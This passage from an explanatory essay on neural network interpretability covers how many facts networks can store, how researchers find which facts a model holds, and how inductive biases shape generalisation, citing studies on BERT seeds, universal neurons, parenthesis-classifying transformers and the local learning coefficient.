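When a network has to get only 90% of the facts right, the number it can store is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. This holds for both hand-coded and trained networks, though the number grows slightly more slowly in hand-coded ones. But trained networks store 9.7 times as many facts as hand-coded ones. Keeping the hand-coded input weights and training only the output weights reduced the gap to 3.5 times. When every fact had to be right, the fully hand-coded networks fell further behind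 as size increased.

For the hand-coded networks, the method and the list of facts are enough to reproduce every weight. The method doesn't get longer as the list grows, so if it took 50 lines of code with 80 characters each, it would be at most 28,000 bits for a thousand facts or a billion. Each neuron also has a clear purpose, although none represents a general property of the facts. A network's lookup can therefore be explainable even when its contents are arbitrary, though the full explanation still has to include the list.

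Trained networks don't seem to use this method. They appear to identify a label by which neurons are active rather than by which are inactive, and their weights take many values, whereas the hand-coded input weights are only −1, 0 or 1. Their larger capacity also suggests that they use some technique the hand-coded networks lack. A hand-coded network that matched their capacity wouldn't be enough to explain them, because two different methods could store the same number of facts. The researchers have another hand-coded design that they think is close to the theoretical limit when there are slightly more neurons than input tokens, but it activates only two neurons per fact, and they doubt that training would find it.

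### Finding out which facts a model has stored

The obvious way to learn which facts a model has stored is to question it. For the athletes, 1,500 questions produce the whole table, and Google DeepMind argues that a complete account of the lookup could contain nothing more. Dai and colleagues had about 253,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences for 27,738 facts, so they could also check whether an answer stayed the same when the wording changed.

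Some of a model's correct answers may be lucky guesses. Suppose a model gives the correct sport for 90% of the athletes and picks at random among three sports when it hasn't stored the answer. If $s$ is the share it has stored, then $s + (1-s)/3 = 0.9$, which gives $s = 0.85$. The correction would be larger if the model could use the athletes' names to guess better than chance.

Questioning the model can also shorten the list for a reader who already has a reference book. Suppose the model disagrees with a sports almanac on 75 of the 1,500 athletes. Identifying those 75 takes about 430 bits, as it did for the irregular plurals, and stating which of the two other sports the model gives for each takes another 75 bits. The total is about 505 bits instead of 2,377. The account is this short only because the almanac contains the rest, but for many purposes a reader mainly wants to know where the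 model is wrong.

Influence functions connect an answer to the training data. They estimate how the model's loss on a question $q$ would change if a training example $z$ had counted slightly more:

$$I(z, q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and $H$ describes how that slope changes as the weights change. A negative value means the example helped the model give the answer. If the examples that most helped the model name Donovan Mitchell's team are all articles about him, the model has probably stored the fact, but if they are about other players with similar names, the answer may be a guess. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, $H$ has nearly eight quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

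Google DeepMind suggests using influence functions to explain why a network produces an answer, as well as how. They would add little for a network trained only on a known table, because it is already clear which training example each answer came from. They could be more informative for a language model, which memorises facts as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Both methods start from a question someone has thought to ask, so neither can show that a list of facts is complete. For example, language models can often reproduce canary strings, unique random sequences that people put in documents to detect whether a model has trained on those documents. A researcher who has the beginning of such a string can check whether the model continues it, but someone who has never seen the string would have almost no chance of asking for it.

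## Accounting for inductive biases

Researchers can test whether a model has stored a fact by asking the model for it. An inductive bias is harder to check because it concerns how a model handles inputs unlike its training data, or what the same training procedure would have produced with a different seed or different data. A circuit describes only how one trained model handles the inputs researchers used to trace it.

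### Why one circuit does not state a bias

As the question-forming networks showed, the bias of a training set-up is a set of probabilities over the rules that its models may learn. If $f_{D,s}$ is the function that a model computes after training on dataset $D$ with random seed $s$, the probability of a function $f$ is

$$P(f \mid D) = \Pr_s\,[\,f_{D,s} = f\,]$$

A circuit explains the network from one training run, which is a single draw from this distribution. A circuit that implements the rule "move the main verb's auxiliary" would look the same whether the set-up produces that rule in 95% of runs or in 5%. Estimating the share takes more training runs, and the estimate improves slowly. If the true share is half, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 15 runs and 5 points with 100.

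The dataset matters too. If every run develops induction heads, that may show only that ordinary text rewards a model for continuing repeated phrases.

Even for a single trained model, a circuit doesn't show what happens on inputs that nobody traced. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. Eighteen of the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. On an unfamiliar type of string, they answered yes only if the string began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings that should get a no. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is a remnant of early training that the models learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. A circuit traced on familiar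 inputs could pass every test on them and still omit the part that determines the model's answers on unfamiliar ones.

### Equal test scores, different generalisation

The same thing happens with ordinary language data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

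On new examples of the familiar kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs of sentences that share all their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copy distinguished them only weakly, and the worst always treated shared words as proof that one sentence implied the other.

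The copies behaved consistently on five of the six main categories in this harder test, so the seed mattered a great deal for only one type of sentence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many stopping points that are equally good for a learner with weak biases, and that a learner with stronger biases might vary less across seeds.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and others later found a trace of this difference in the weights. Two models lie in the same basin if a path through the space of possible weights connects them without a large rise in loss. Sorting the 100 copies by basin gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by how they handled the misleading sentences. Researchers can therefore use basins to tell which models generalise alike without tracing any circuit, though they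 still have to test one model from each basin to learn which rule the group follows.

### What recurs from one run to another

A finding about one model can say something about its set-up only if some part of it recurs in other runs. Single neurons mostly don't recur. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they searched each of the other four models $m$ for the neuron $j$ whose activations had the highest correlation $\rho$ with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation $\bar\rho$ that they could find after randomly mixing together the neurons in each layer of the other model:

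$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

The subtraction matters because a large layer will contain something that correlates with almost any neuron. If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and the mixed layers give 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with about 4.2% in the small one. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. For example, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text.

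The share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the cutoff. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a later study of small GPT-2 models, found 5.7% with a cutoff of 0.5, 11.3% with 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. It also reports that removing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. That would mean about 94% of the MLP neurons contribute almost nothing to the predictions, which is surprising enough to need independent confirmation.

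Networks whose neurons don't match can still carry out the same algorithm, as the modular-addition networks did with different frequencies. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for this in the Pythia models by following the Mary and John circuit through training (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept doing the task. The researchers also measured how much each step of the algorithm depended on the expected type of head. These scores stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, and were generally above 50%.

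The algorithm was also similar in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the 160-million-parameter model, unlike larger ones, did not use duplicate-token heads. The Pythia counterparts of GPT-2's negative name movers lowered the score of the wrong name instead of the right one, which helped the models answer correctly.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this study as evidence that high-level mechanisms stay the same while the neurons involved change. The study followed attention heads rather than neurons, and compared stages of training and model sizes rather than seeds. But Biderman and colleagues reasonably conclude, much as Hu and colleagues do, that a theory should describe what stays the same across such changes. They also warn that in some settings even the high-level mechanism varies from run to run.

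Comparisons across seeds exist for a simpler part. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. For a text of $n$ tokens, he measured a head's average attention $A_h$ from each token to the one before:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

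In nearly all the models, the highest value of $R_h$ rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. One curve fitted to every seed and size explained 95% of the variance. These heads' positions in the network were much less consistent. Trott therefore separates several claims that researchers tend to conflate when they say two models share a mechanism: that its parts serve the same function, appear at the same time in training, are in the same place, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space.

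Agreement of this kind is limited evidence about bias, because the training data may explain it. The Pythia models have similar architectures and trained on the same data, and attending to the previous token is useful for predicting almost any text. The BERT copies disagreed about sentences on which their training data gave little guidance, and those are the cases where a bias has to determine the answer.

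### Predicting unseen behaviour from attention patterns

Li and colleagues designed their parenthesis experiment so that more than one rule would fit the training data. Half of the training strings had properly nested parentheses, and the right answer was yes. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the right answer was no. A model could therefore succeed in training by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. The test strings, such as "())(()", had equal counts but bad nesting, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

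The team trained 270 models with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer and three levels of weight decay, using 15 combinations of initial weights and data order for each design. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order could shift accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule, most two-layer models leaned towards it, and the three-layer models varied widely.

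Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the rule in the models' attention on familiar strings. In "())(()", there are more closing parentheses than opening ones by the third symbol, which they call a violation. They counted a head as hierarchical if its attention from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer, separated violations from other symbols in at least 80% of the relevant strings.

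Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings. But only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) offers a likely reason why the other 32% lacked one. It shows that a transformer can handle nested brackets almost perfectly using many different attention patterns, many of which have no obvious interpretation.

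The team built predictors using some models and evaluated the predictors on others. A predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another type, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Randomly chosen new models | New combinations of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
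| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar models are available for comparison, knowing the training settings is more useful for predicting how a model will generalise than examining its internals, but attention becomes valuable when the settings are new. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than the attention head that researchers could interpret, so it is possible to predict a model's generalisation from its internals without understanding how it generalises.

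The evidence is weaker for English questions. Li and colleagues examined 79 models for heads that attend to the main verb's auxiliary. They found one in 59 models, and 76% of those followed the main-verb rule on unfamiliar sentences. But the reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models followed it, so predicting that every model follows the rule would have been right almost as often. The absence of the head is more informative, since only about 40% of the models without it followed the rule.

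Li and colleagues also tested whether the attention patterns cause the behaviour, by forcing the parenthesis models to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Models with heads that attend more to violations in the test strings became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if those heads help. Models with heads that attend more to the other symbols became better at applying it. Attention to these other symbols was associated with the nesting rule across the population, even though it interfered with the rule in each model. For English questions, ablating the heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point.

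The contrast between the two types of parenthesis head holds when the researchers classify heads by their attention on the test strings. When they instead classify heads by their attention on familiar strings, as they did for prediction, ablating heads of either type tends to reduce accuracy. A quarter of the heads placed in the second group based on familiar strings switch to attending to violations on the test strings. A head's label can therefore fail to apply to new inputs, even when the presence of that type of head predicts how the model will handle them.

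The ablations also show that testing a mechanism only on familiar inputs can be misleading. Forcing equal attention had large effects on the test strings but lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

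Li and colleagues conclude that a correlation can be useful without a causal explanation, much as geneticists can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without tracing every step. They also cite a study by Huang and others in which causal features predicted errors on new inputs better than non-causal ones, so tracing causes may still help. The greater obstacle is practical, because they needed hundreds of small models to establish their correlations and acknowledge that this may not be possible with real-world models.

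### Probing a finished model from outside

Researchers can also test for a bias without examining the model's internals. The inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* adapts a foundation model to many small datasets and compares the functions the model extrapolates with those allowed by a proposed world model, such as Newton's laws.

The comparison is easiest to see when the world has a limited number of states. In a board game, for instance, different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Let $\phi(x)$ be the position after the moves $x$, and let $\hat f$ be the function that the model learns from one small dataset. Two scores then measure the bias:

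$$\Pr[\hat f(x) = \hat f(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')], \qquad \Pr[\hat f(x) \neq \hat f(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')]$$

A model biased towards the game's real structure should score highly on both. One score isn't enough, because a model that gave every input the same answer would get a perfect 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

In the paper's best-known result, a model trained on simulated orbits predicted them accurately, but when the researchers adapted it to new physics tasks, such as predicting forces, it did not behave as if it had learned Newtonian mechanics. The force law that best described its predictions even changed between samples of solar systems. This finding can be stated briefly and required no circuit analysis, but it shows only that the model lacks a bias toward Newtonian mechanics, without identifying the bias it has. The researchers also had to choose the candidate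 law in advance. And because adapting the model is a form of training, a different procedure might bring out a different tendency.

### Simplicity as a general bias

Other researchers look for a tendency that holds across tasks, usually a preference for simple functions. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains why people suspected such a preference. Large image classifiers can memorise entirely random labels, so their size does not force them to find general rules, yet they generalise well when the labels are real.

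The preference might already exist before any training. Valle Pérez and others studied this by giving a network random weights and asking which function it computes. If $P(f)$ is the probability of getting the function $f$, and $K(f)$ is an estimate of how many bits it takes to describe $f$, their result has roughly the form

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. With $a = 1$, each extra bit of description halves the upper limit on the probability.

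A single neuron is a small example of this. Suppose it receives two inputs, each either 1 or −1, and outputs yes if their weighted sum plus a bias is positive, and no otherwise. There are 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two such inputs. If we draw the two weights and the bias from the same bell curve centred on zero, we can calculate the exact probability that the neuron computes each function.

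| Type of function | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores at least one input | 6 | 10.8% |
| AND, OR and similar | 8 | 4.4% |
| XOR and its opposite | 2 | 0% |

Now suppose that the training data contain only the two cases in which the first input is 1, and the answer is yes both times. Four functions fit these data. "Always yes" and "copy the first input" have a probability of 36% each, and two versions of OR have 14% each. The random neuron is more likely to compute a simpler function, but the two simplest are equally likely and give different answers whenever the first input is −1, so different random draws would generalise differently.

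Gradient descent could have changed these odds, because it doesn't sample networks at random. Chris Mingard and colleagues compared how often training reached a particular function with the estimated probability that a random network that fitted the training data would compute it. The two were closely correlated, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the architecture and the starting distribution of the weights.

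The order in which networks learn can add to their bias towards simple patterns. Biderman and colleagues describe evidence that language models' early predictions follow the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples. They also raise the possibility that networks favour patterns that are frequent in the data, and that these happen to be simple.

The theory that networks prefer simple functions is short, but it predicts little until someone defines simplicity. In Li's experiment, adding weight decay made two-layer models more likely to choose the nesting rule, but made one-layer and three-layer models more likely to choose the counting rule. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, then which rule is simpler depends on the architecture. The simpler rule may also be wrong, as it was for the BERT copies that only checked for shared words.

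### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory offers a measure of simplicity that doesn't require a list of possible functions. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) mention it as a common source of tools for studying how networks develop during training. The measure is the local learning coefficient, usually written $\lambda$. Take a trained model's weights and consider the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, this volume shrinks approximately as

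$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

if we ignore a slowly changing logarithmic factor. For example, if a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the acceptable weights form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value, and the acceptable weights form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Then $\lambda = 1/2$. A low coefficient means that the model doesn't need to set its weights very precisely.

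An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in a model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$, but large networks can have much lower values because many changes to their weights do not change the loss. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by randomly varying the weights around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises.

The theory connects this number to what a learner would choose. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ training examples, the best solution is roughly the one with the smallest value of

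$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the average loss per example. Each unit of $\lambda$ costs $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 bits with a million examples. Suppose one solution has a coefficient that is 10 lower than another's, but its average loss is higher by 0.001. With fewer than about 117,000 examples, the learner prefers the solution with the lower coefficient. With more data, it prefers the more accurate one. A bias can therefore change with the amount of data, even if the architecture and the task stay the same.

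This is much closer to a statement of bias than a circuit is, because it predicts what would have happened with a different dataset. But networks trained by gradient descent are not Bayesian learners, so the prediction is approximate. The coefficient also reduces a whole model to one number, so two models could follow different rules and have the same coefficient, which would not show which rule either one follows.

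### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, 2026) argue that results about training are coming together into a theory they call learning mechanics. It would start from the basic equations of training and predict coarse statistics, such as a model's performance or the overall shape of its loss. They expect it to describe average cases accurately and leave out most of the detail.

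One of their examples is the "edge of stability". Suppose the loss along one direction in weight space is $\tfrac{1}{2}s w^2$, where $s$ measures how sharply it curves. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta s)\,w$$

The weight moves towards the minimum only if the curvature $s$ is below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, that limit is 200. When networks train on all their data at every step, the sharpest curvature often rises close to the limit and stays there. Someone who knows only the step size can therefore predict this curvature, even in a network with millions of weights. The limit is also a kind of bias, since a larger step size keeps training away from sharply curved solutions.

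Simon and colleagues collect four other types of evidence: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinitely wide layers, methods for separating the effects of different training settings, and patterns that recur in very different systems. They concede that the theory will probably fail for many small or hand-built networks, which may include some of the models that circuit researchers understand best.

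They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and they don't see the second as a replacement for the first. Physics applies to every animal, but you need biology to find out where a particular animal's heart is. Biderman and colleagues would also want researchers in both fields to predict a model's behaviour from its training set-up before the run finishes, and eventually to use that knowledge to choose what the model learns. Existing laws predict loss fairly well, but specific behaviours much less well.

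Even a perfect law for test accuracy would predict about 84% for all 100 BERT copies, but it would not identify which copies confuse the doctor with the lawyer. A more detailed theory might predict what share of the copies do so, but anyone about to use one would still have to test that copy or look inside it.
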